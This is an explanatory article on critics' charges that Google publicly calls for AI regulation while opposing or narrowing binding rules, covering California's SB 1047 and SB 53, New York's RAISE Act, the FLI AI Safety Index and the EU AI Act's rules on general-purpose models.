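# Criticism of Google's AI lobbying: public calls for regulation and opposition to binding rules

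## What Google says about AI regulation, and what its critics charge

Google is one of a handful of companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Its research division, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models, and its parent company, Alphabet, has one of the largest corporate lobbying operations in Washington. Google's executives have publicly called for AI regulation since 2020. Advocacy groups, journalists and AI safety researchers say the company resists or weakens binding rules (legal duties that an authority or court can enforce with penalties) once legislators draft them. Google responds that it wants regulation done well, and that a badly drafted law would deprive people of the technology's benefits.

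Google and its critics have argued over AI regulation in California, New York, Brussels and Congress, and much of the dispute is about what Google asked for. Its executives have always attached conditions to their support for regulation, and some of the laws that critics blame the company for opposing do not meet those conditions.

### From Pichai's call to Walker's principles

Google was still hesitant about regulation in February 2019, just after it published a white paper on AI governance. Charina Chou, a policy lead who co-wrote the paper, said it was "not necessarily super obvious" what governments should regulate, according to Biometric Update.

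Sundar Pichai took a firmer line a year later, shortly after he became chief executive of Alphabet as well as Google. He wrote in the Financial Times that AI was too important not to regulate, and repeated the call in Brussels on 20 January 2020, at an event of the think tank Bruegel. According to Drozdiak (2020), *‘A.I. needs to be regulated’*, Pichai wanted "a proportionate approach" and said that "we don't have to start from scratch". He thought Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, and its rules for medical devices would serve as foundations in some fields, while self-driving cars would need new rules. The European Union was weeks away from presenting its plans for AI, and a draft Bloomberg had obtained included possible binding requirements in sectors such as healthcare and transport. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) called the embrace of regulation the hottest trend among Silicon Valley executives,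 "As long as the rules are written on their terms."

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, added to Pichai's statement that AI is too important not to regulate, saying it is also "too important not to regulate well". Walker (2024) explained what he meant by "well" in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, published on 26 June 2024. He argued that lawmakers should fill gaps in existing law, since anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it. He wanted existing agencies to police AI in their own fields, with support from a centre of technical expertise such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. He thought a single regime for all of AI made no more sense than a "Department of Engines". He also called for national rules that match international standards where possible, at a time when he counted more than 600 AI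 bills in the states. His other requests were for spending on innovation as well as safeguards, regulation that focuses on AI systems' outputs rather than the computer science inside them, and copyright rules that allow training on public data while letting website owners opt out.

In the same post, Walker endorsed five bills from the AI roadmap that a bipartisan group of senators had published a month earlier. PYMNTS's *AI Regulation* names two of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, the first would formally establish an AI Safety Institute at NIST to write voluntary guidelines and develop tests for advanced models. It would also create prize competitions and testbeds with national laboratories. The AI Grand Challenges Act would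 award prizes for AI research (Axios, 2024). As described in these sources, neither bill puts an enforceable duty on companies that build AI models.

The Future of AI Innovation Act stalled in 2024 despite broad industry support, and senators brought it back in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Google has kept endorsing similar bills. On 11 June 2026 it backed eight more proposals, including bills to measure AI's effect on jobs and to scale up training. These endorsements are good evidence that Google wants government involved in AI, but very little evidence of its attitude to binding rules, because the bills it picked contain few or none.

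### The "bold and responsible" defence

Google was already using the phrase behind its principles in May 2023, when Walker (2023), in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, announced a white paper for policymakers. The white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, urges governments to seize AI's potential "boldly and responsibly" and groups its recommendations under opportunity, responsibility and security. Google's *Our views on AI Policy* still uses the wording in 2026. The phrase joins two aims that a legislator might otherwise trade against each other. Walker called responsibility and opportunity "two sides of the same coin" in an interview for Fox Business' *Google releases 'AI Opportunity Agenda' for policymakers*. On this view, a rule that delays a useful product also does harm, which legislators should weigh when considering the rule.

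Google makes this argument at greatest length in *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, an undated paper that repeats Pichai's line and concedes that self-regulation is "not enough". The paper argues that AI is a multi-purpose technology whose risk comes mainly from how it is used. For example, using facial recognition to confirm police officers' identities creates a different risk from using it for surveillance, and an email system with AI features does not become dangerous because a police department runs it. The paper therefore recommends regulating applications and not "the science of AI itself", much as no single law governs mathematics. Under this approach, health agencies would assess AI in medical devices, and energy regulators would assess it in power grids.

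According to the paper, regulators should compare an AI system with the people or processes it would replace, not with perfection. If an imperfect system performs a life-saving task better than current practice, refusing to use it may be irresponsible. The paper also says regulators should weigh the likelihood and severity of harm, along with the benefits society would forgo without the system.

Google accepts that somebody should assess and document the risks before any launch, and it says deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, should do this "since only they know the intended context of its use". A company that supplies a multi-purpose system can describe how it built the system and what the system's limits are, but it cannot verify how customers use it.

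The first two steps are hard to fault for most uses of AI. A hospital regulator knows more about diagnosis than a general AI office would, and banning an imperfect but life-saving tool would lead to deaths. The assignment of duties is more open to challenge. It is also where Google's commercial interest is plainest, because Google supplies multi-purpose models to other businesses, though it would still owe a deployer's duties for its own products, such as Search and Gmail. The main question is whether some dangers belong to the model itself. If a model can find and exploit flaws in software, every product built on it inherits that ability, and only the developer can test for it before anyone else has access. Google's own paper partly supports this objection, because its risk scale allows a harm that is "catastrophic" but "very unlikely" to count as high-risk. Yet the paper leaves the assessment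 to deployers, few of whom could detect such a harm.

In its statements up to 2024, Google thus accepted a fair amount of regulation, including sector rules for medicine, finance or transport, the enforcement of existing law against AI products, voluntary technical standards, and risk assessments that deployers write and regulators can inspect. It ruled out a single law for all AI and separate regimes in each state and, by implication, duties placed on developers because of a model's capability or the computing power used to train it. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most powerful models, would have imposed such duties at state level, but the governor vetoed it. In June 2026 Google changed its position on one point, proposing a separate regulatory regime for the national security risks of frontier AI.

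### Three charges

Critics often conflate three accusations that need different proof. One is that Google fights the rules it calls for. To establish this, a critic needs a binding bill that meets Google's published conditions, and a letter or testimony from Google opposing it. If the bill does not meet those conditions, Google's opposition shows only that its support for regulation is much narrower than its slogan. That is a reasonable complaint about the slogan, but it does not show that Google contradicted itself.

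Critics also accuse Google of narrowing rules so that they barely constrain it. To prove this, a critic has to compare the original wording with the wording Google requested and the wording that passed, and then show that the change relieves Google's own products or moves a duty onto someone else. Even if the final wording matches Google's request exactly, there is some doubt about whether Google caused the change, since several companies usually ask for the same amendment.

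Critics also accuse Google of concealing its work on legislation from the public. Private meetings with officials are ordinary and do not prove much. Evidence for the charge has to come from internal documents, correspondence or meeting notes, and the charge becomes serious when these contradict the company's public statements.

VentureBeat published an early version of the narrowing charge within a week of Pichai's op-ed. Its columnist accepted that Pichai wanted regulation but argued that his reasons were commercial. He noted that many privacy advocates regard the GDPR, Pichai's one example of a good foundation for regulation, as a boon for Google and Facebook, and he argued that AI rules would almost certainly raise barriers for smaller competitors. He expected Google to spend its lobbying money, roughly $150 million over the previous decade by The Washington Post's count, on making sure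 that AI regulation helped Google. This account of Google's motive is plausible, but the evidence was thin because the EU had not yet proposed an AI law for anyone to amend.

People who want less regulation hold a similar suspicion. Creative Collaboration's *Here’s how Google thinks AI should be regulated* (2024) quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accusing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "fear-mongering" that would leave a few companies in control of AI. LeCun thought these companies were asking for too much regulation, while safety advocates think Google accepts too little. Both could be partly right if Google favoured rules that cost newcomers more than they cost Google, but checking that would again require looking at the text of particular rules.

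### Where lobbying leaves a trace

Companies that lobby the US federal government file quarterly reports listing their total spending, the topics and bill numbers they lobbied on, the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted, and their lobbyists' names. The reports do not show which side a company took or how much it spent on each topic. Companies' positions appear instead in letters to legislators and comments to agencies. Many of these letters come from trade associations, which lobby on behalf of the member companies that fund them. Google states on its *Transparency* page that it respects these associations' independence and does not necessarily endorse all their positions. An association's letter is therefore weaker evidence of Google's position than a letter from Google, even though Google helps fund the association. To obtain emails and meeting notes, researchers mostly depend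 on freedom-of-information requests, which can take months or years.

Alphabet reported spending $5.3 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, or about $58,000 a day, and paid for 111 lobbyists, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Meta spent nearly $6 million in the same quarter. For the third quarter of 2025, Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) put Google at $3.6 million, though the two counts may not cover the same entities. None of these figures is specific to AI, since the same lobbyists also work on privacy, content moderation, digital taxes and trade. In Europe, companies declare their yearly lobbying costs in the EU's Transparency Register; Google's own page covers its American spending and gives no European total.

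Google's record on campaign money differs from that of some rivals. The company stated in February 2026 that it had never used corporate funds for independent expenditures, which are ads for or against a candidate that the spender pays for directly. It does give corporate money to state and local candidates and to some political organisations, but forbids trade associations to spend its dues on politics. Its employees also fund a political action committee, NetPAC, which began giving to selected state candidates in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI guardrails, and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, which has raised over $125 million to fight what it regards as burdensome AI rules. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, recorded both facts in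 a review of company conduct and listed no comparable gift by Google.

### The AI Safety Index

That review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), is the clearest recent statement of safety researchers' case against Google. The summer edition, published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a survey that Google DeepMind answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies from A to F in six domains, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

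Google DeepMind received a C, with a score of 2.01, placing third behind Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28). One of the main findings is that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where leaders' public messages diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. Reviewers saw the gap most clearly at Google DeepMind and xAI, and described Google DeepMind as "largely uncooperative on policy". The institute advised Google DeepMind to align its policy positions with its leaders' stated safety commitments, and gave OpenAI nearly the same advice. The criticism falls within Google DeepMind's best domain, information sharing and public messaging, where it earned a B-. Policy engagement is only one of ten indicators in that domain.

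Reviewers had little evidence on this point. The entry for Google DeepMind under "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations" covers six subjects. On three state bills (Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act), it reports opposition from trade associations or industry groups linked to Google, but none from Google itself. On the other three subjects, it says Google opposed SB 1047, opposed treating general-purpose models as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, and favoured federal leadership over differing state rules. The entry cites a document only for the last of these positions, Google's 2025 response to the US AI Action Plan. It could support a charge of opposition if the letters on SB 1047 and the AI Act were added, but it contains almost no evidence of narrowing or concealment.

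The Index is not neutral either. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI rules, and one indicator measures whether companies endorsed a statement the institute promoted that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The grading scale reserves an A for companies that advocate stronger safety standards, so a company with sound reasons to oppose a particular bill would still lose marks. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether she graded Google's policy record.

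The finding about rhetoric also depends on which executive's statements are considered. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has compared the risks of AI to climate change and signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction. Pichai told a summit in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out, and Walker's seven principles refer to "known risks" and "actual harm". Google's lobbyists report to Walker, who reports to Pichai. The lobbyists' positions in legislatures conflict with Hassabis's warnings far more than with anything Pichai or Walker has promised.

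## Opposing state bills on the most powerful models

Senate Bill 1047 in California, Google's home state, was an early test of the company's call for regulation. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. Google wrote to lawmakers opposing the bill while it was before the Assembly, the legislature's other house.

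### What SB 1047 required

The bill applied only to developers of "covered models". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the June draft, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model (train it further) also counted as a developer. Training the most advanced models at the time had taken roughly a tenth as many operations as the main threshold, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

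The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to specify the tests the developer would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It had 72 hours to report any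 safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

The bill would also have required data-centre operators to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to cut them off. Google sells computing power through Google Cloud, so the bill would have applied to it as both a developer and a supplier.

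The state attorney general would enforce the bill. Under the June draft, penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of building the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the attorney general. The committee called these requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, the risk assessments broadly matched official guidelines and procedures developers already claimed to follow, and the shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's own control. The committee had just proposed amendments that strengthened the bill, so it was not a neutral judge.

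### The August amendments and Anthropic's letter

Wiener weakened the bill on 15 August 2024, when it passed the Assembly's appropriations committee. He dropped the plan for a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and developers would instead submit their safety measures to the attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). He also removed the penalty of perjury for false safety certifications, which opponents had described as a threat to jail startup founders.

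The journalist Casey Newton, in *Kill AI Bill*, lists three more concessions. The attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause it. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open-source model was exempt.

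The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* kept the protocol, the testing, the shutdown requirement and the whistleblower protections. It also kept outside audits but started them earlier, requiring one every year from January 2026, whereas the June draft had required them from 2028.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which Google is an investor, proposed many of the concessions. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in June that the regulation came too early. On 23 July the company sent legislators a "support if amended" letter, asking them to drop the new agency and the enforcement of safety practices before any harm had occurred. Under its alternative, described in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), developers would write their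 own safety plans. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to it.

Wiener was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred, but he conceded much of it. Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Anthropic's earlier letter requesting changes had disappointed safety groups, which had expected the company to welcome oversight, and it weakened the bill somewhat. But Anthropic also showed that a large developer could object to much of SB 1047, specify the changes it wanted, and accept the result.

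### Google's objections

Before the August amendments, Google wrote to lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. According to a July 2025 Future of Life Institute sheet on companies' lobbying, Google also argued that the safety rules would burden developers and stifle innovation, that evaluations before release and state oversight could fragment regulation, and that California should align itself with federal efforts.

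The warning about California's standing is only half persuasive. SB 1047 covered any company doing business in the state, so a developer could not have escaped it by moving its laboratories to Texas. It could have withheld its models from Californians, much as Meta had recently withheld some models from Europe, so the point about deployment is stronger. The August amendments weakened the objection by removing the perjury clause and limiting lawsuits, but they could not eliminate it. Taken at face value, it counts against any state law of this kind, whatever its contents, because the first state to bind frontier developers will always be less favourable to them than the other 49.

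SB 1047 kept its requirement to evaluate models before release. Google had already promised to test its models, so the bill would mainly have added a legal duty to test them and a penalty for failing to do so.

Opponents had a better argument about responsibility for other people's changes to a model. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), issued with other business groups after the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be "automatically liable" for models that third parties had built from theirs. It compared this to blaming an engine designer for any dangerous vehicle later built around the engine. The phrase was wrong, because the bill asked for reasonable care, but that standard only eased a real problem, which the Assembly's own analysts had raised in June. The original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy until someone had used nearly a third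 of the original computing power to change it. Yet OpenAI had said that its models began to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). Leaked figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, some 65 million times as many. The analysts doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across so wide a range of changes.

The amendments largely addressed the complaint about state oversight by dropping the proposed agency, but they could not address the preference for federal rules. Wiener said he too would rather have one strong federal law but did not expect Congress to pass it. The Chamber's coalition replied that the federal government was already acting, citing draft guidance the Commerce Department had issued under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Republican platform had promised to repeal that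 order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than four months after the fight over SB 1047 ended.

The large companies wrote at length about testing and costs but said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, which Google declined to discuss with The Markup. Google could have endorsed those protections while opposing the rest of the bill.

Google's opposition to SB 1047 was consistent with Walker's seven principles, so none of this proves that Google fought a rule it had called for. The principles favoured national rules that focus on what AI systems produce, whereas SB 1047 was a state bill that would have imposed duties on models because of their size. Google still opposed the bill after it was amended. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google among the opponents at the end of September, alongside Meta and OpenAI.

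### Supporters and the veto

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, backed the bill. Hinton, who had worked on AI at Google, said it took "a very sensible approach" to balancing AI's promise against its risks, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. On 9 September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI sent the governor a letter urging him to sign the bill, according to the Wikipedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The letter shows that some people inside Google DeepMind disagreed with the company's position, but the total of 113 covers five companies, so it is unclear how many.

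Experts were also divided. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed the bill, as did Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked for a veto.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

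Newsom's complaint about settings and uses closely matches Google's view that lawmakers should regulate applications. His point about small models, however, supports a law covering more developers. He also did not accept that California should leave the matter to Washington, and announced that he would work with Li and others on guardrails for the state. Venture capitalists, academics and members of Congress were also pressing him, so it is impossible to say how much Google's opposition mattered.

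### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In 2025 Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, which drew on the report of the governor's expert group. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Any frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers but prescribes no safety standard and creates no new liability for harm. In *What They Are Saying*, Wiener's office presented the law as codifying the voluntary commitments that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

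Two trade associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed California's SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Three others, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed it unless legislators amended it. Google belongs to TechNet and CCIA and helps fund the Chamber of Progress. The committee's summary, from 11 September 2025, lists Anthropic as a supporter and gives no position for Google.

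By then legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They deleted independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also let developers keep risk assessments of internally used models private, provided the state's emergency office received a confidential summary. They raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million a year, which did not help a company of Google's size. The lower penalty clearly helped Google. At the rate Alphabet reported for the spring of 2026, it spends $1 million on federal lobbying about every 17 days. But the committee attributes the changes to the opposition in general, so they cannot be attributed to Google without a document showing that it asked for them.

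Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had passed its own frontier bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, that June. Tech:NYC, a local industry group, and CCIA both asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, arguing that it could hamper innovation and fragment regulation. She signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the most demanding bills have since failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do have become law.

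### Can Google answer for its trade associations?

The claim that Google opposed the RAISE Act is based on these groups' opposition. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 sheet lists the act under Google's name but says only that "industry groups with ties to Google DeepMind" opposed it. The sheet cites a Gothamist article for Tech:NYC's view and CCIA's letter to Hochul for CCIA's, but nothing that Google wrote.

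The sheet treats Meta differently, stating that the company itself opposed the act "through multiple affiliated groups". It cites the same article and the same CCIA letter, along with a letter from another alliance. The evidence for the two companies is similar, and the milder wording is more accurate. Some of the sheet's links contain a tag that ChatGPT adds, which suggests that its compilers found part of their material with a chatbot. The entries may still be correct, but this is a reason to check the original letters before repeating them.

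A company's membership in a trade association does not show that it shares the association's position on a bill. In August 2024, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all belonged to TechNet, which opposed SB 1047. Google also opposed the bill in its own name, but Anthropic was offering to support it in return for amendments.

Still, a company that pays for an association's work bears some responsibility for it, especially if the company stays silent. Lovely noted that some AI companies were letting trade associations speak for them on SB 1047. A member can then benefit from opposition that it never has to defend in public. The evidence here supports saying that Google helped fund groups that fought SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not that Google itself opposed the bills.

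### Google's claim to have supported state laws

Google responds that it has long preferred federal rules to a different regime in each state. In 2026 it said that it had supported state laws requiring safety frameworks, a description that fits SB 53 and the final version of the RAISE Act. The significance of that support depends on when Google gave it. An endorsement in the spring of 2025 could have helped SB 53 keep its audits, but by endorsing the bill after the legislature had passed it, Google would have given up very little.

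If Google supported SB 53, the available evidence suggests it did so late. Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee listed among the bill's supporters in September 2025, days before the final vote, although the committee cautioned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the latest amendments. When Wiener's office collected praise for the bill the following week, it quoted researchers, startup founders and nonprofits, but nobody from Google. This conclusion would be wrong if Google sent an earlier letter of support.

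Google's own proposals have also been weaker than what SB 1047 would have required. In June 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) suggested voluntary independent audits of frontier models under federal oversight.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the voluntary commitments

The business coalition against SB 1047 argued that many of its members were already making AI safer through voluntary commitments to the White House. Google made those commitments in July 2023, including one to publish a report on each significant new model with the results of safety evaluations. Google made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

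On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without such a report. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said that Google had tested the model for safety and would publish a model card, which describes a model's capabilities and risks, when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, before general availability. Critics complained that it had too little detail for outsiders to judge the model's risks.

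Google's explanation has some merit, because a limited trial can reveal problems before a wider launch and the White House commitments set no deadline for reports. But this trial was fairly broad. Google offered the model to paying subscribers at once and to all Gemini app users within days, so many people were using it before outsiders could read anything about its safety tests. Whether that broke a promise depends on what "release" means, and no authority had the power to decide.

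SB 53 would have changed that by requiring a frontier developer to publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. The law counts a model as deployed once third parties can use it, but exempts access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could have pointed to the "experimental" label, but it would have had to persuade California's attorney general that an app open to the public was mainly an evaluation, or face a penalty of up to $1 million.

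## Narrowing European duties on general-purpose models

In Brussels, Google and its critics have argued mainly about whom a law should bind. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 focused on how AI is used. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and impose heavy duties on "high-risk" uses in fields such as education, employment and law enforcement. Google said this struck "an appropriate balance" between preventing harm and promoting innovation, according to the New Statesman. But it asked lawmakers to distinguish companies that supply general-purpose AI from those that deploy it.

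The proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which have many possible uses and include Google's Gemini. The Commission at first saw no need even to define them, "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. In 2022 France, then chairing the Council, proposed duties for their developers. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) likened fitting such systems into a law that regulates uses to putting a square peg in a round hole.

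### Who would have to test a loan-screening tool

Suppose a bank builds a tool on Gemini to screen loan applications. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, and a model that learns from past lending may score applicants lower because of their skin colour. Under every version of the law, the bank would have to test its tool for accuracy and bias, document the results and arrange human oversight. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a business that uses someone else's AI system for a high-risk purpose takes on a provider's duties. The versions differ in what they would require of Google.

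| Version of the law | What Google would have to do for Gemini |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Nothing specific to general-purpose models |
| Council position, December 2022 | Meet adapted high-risk requirements, because customers might use Gemini in high-risk products |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, and publish a summary of copyrighted training data |
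| Final Act, 2024 | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce "systemic risks" |

The Council's version looks the strictest. In an expert statement to the German parliament, Muller quoted its rule that regulators should judge a general-purpose system by its "possible use". But the Council left it to the Commission to decide later which requirements would apply.

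### What Google asked for in 2022 and 2023

In April 2022, Marian Croak, the Google vice president who oversaw responsible AI, presented the company's position at a Politico conference that Google sponsored. She argued that general-purpose models should not have to comply with the high-risk rules, according to *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023). Schyns wrote the report for Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. The group obtained a paper that Google sent the Commission in July 2022, in which Google argued that the rules on data, human oversight and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Google also called general-purpose systems "purpose neutral", according to *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules* (Perrigo, 2023).

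Google argued that only the deployer knows how a model will be used. A developer that doesn't know a bank will use its model to screen loans cannot pick representative test cases or decide when a loan officer should overrule the tool. Critics replied that only the developer knows how it trained the model and can change it. More than 50 institutions and experts made this case in an open letter in April 2023. One of them, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, said an exemption would spare the companies that make the most important choices about how these models work.

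The bank can test Gemini for bias without seeing inside it, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the answers. If it finds bias, it can only change its instructions, train the model further where Google allows this, or stop using Gemini. Google can look for the cause in its training data and fix it for every customer. So Google had good grounds for refusing to run the bank's tests, but its argument does not justify exempting developers from testing and documenting their own models.

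By September 2023 Google had accepted some regulation of models, but very little. It told EU governments that the law should cover only the most capable models, and only "when they are deployed for high-risk uses", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. It wanted to limit transparency duties to deepfakes, which would have exempted most chatbot text, and to delete the duty to disclose copyrighted training data. It also objected to reporting models' environmental impact.

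In October negotiators considered a stricter tier for "very capable" models, with outside vetting. Google asked them to reject it, comparing the approach to regulating the details of a car's production instead of crash-testing the car. The comparison undercuts Google's argument, because having outsiders test a finished model is much closer to crash-testing a car than to regulating its production.

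### What the final Act kept

The Act does not label general-purpose models high-risk by default, which was Google's main request in 2022, but Google did not get most of what it asked for in 2023. Developers have duties regardless of how customers use their models, and stricter rules cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in SB 1047. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, and chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI. Breaking the rules on models can bring a fine of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53.

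It is also hard to isolate Google's part in the concession it did get. Microsoft and several trade associations opposed the high-risk label too, and the US government sent European officials a paper with similar objections in September 2022. Parliament dropped its own plan for a blanket label in the spring of 2023. That November, Germany, France and Italy tried to replace the planned duties on models with codes of conduct. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, attributed their proposal to pressure from the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and warned that it would shift costs and liability onto thousands of smaller businesses and public agencies.

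### The meeting counts

Bram Vranken, a researcher at the observatory, accused technology companies of calling for regulation in public while they "fiercely resisted any form of regulation of foundation models" in private. ("Foundation model" was the usual term in 2023 for a general-purpose model.) Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that corporate interests accounted for 66 percent (185 of 277) of the meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament held in 2023, and 86 percent (84 of 97) of those held by senior Commission officials.

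These figures show that business had far more access than anyone else, but they cover all companies and trade associations, including European ones whose interests differed from Google's. The researchers counted any meeting whose description mentioned AI, so some may not have concerned the Act. Most MEPs could choose whether to report their meetings, and nobody had to report meetings with MEPs' assistants, who do much of the drafting. The counts also leave out the Council, where governments argued over the rules on models.

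MEPs recorded 28 meetings on AI with Google in the years up to January 2023, more than with any other organisation but under 3 percent of their total of 1,012. In 2023 Google had ten meetings on AI with commissioners and their staff, while all civil society groups together had twelve. These counts do not show that the meetings led officials to change any rule, and the Act that followed contained duties Google had opposed.

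The papers are also weak evidence of concealment. The July 2022 paper repeated privately what Croak had said publicly three months earlier. The 2023 papers contain detailed requests that the public did not see at the time, but the requests fit Google's published preference for regulating applications.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes developers' duties only in general terms, so the Commission had thirteen experts draft a Code of Practice on how to meet them. Drafting began in September 2024. Signing is voluntary, and the Code creates no obligations of its own, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. A developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act.

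In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. This was true by headcount, since about 1,000 people and organisations took part. But Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl reported in *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025) that developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, while other participants mostly submitted questions online and voted on them. Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to take part.

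The report's comparison of drafts is stronger evidence than its complaints about access. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for this assessment to be optional, and the third draft made it so. Both companies also complained that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft replaced a duty to check datasets bought or borrowed from others with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

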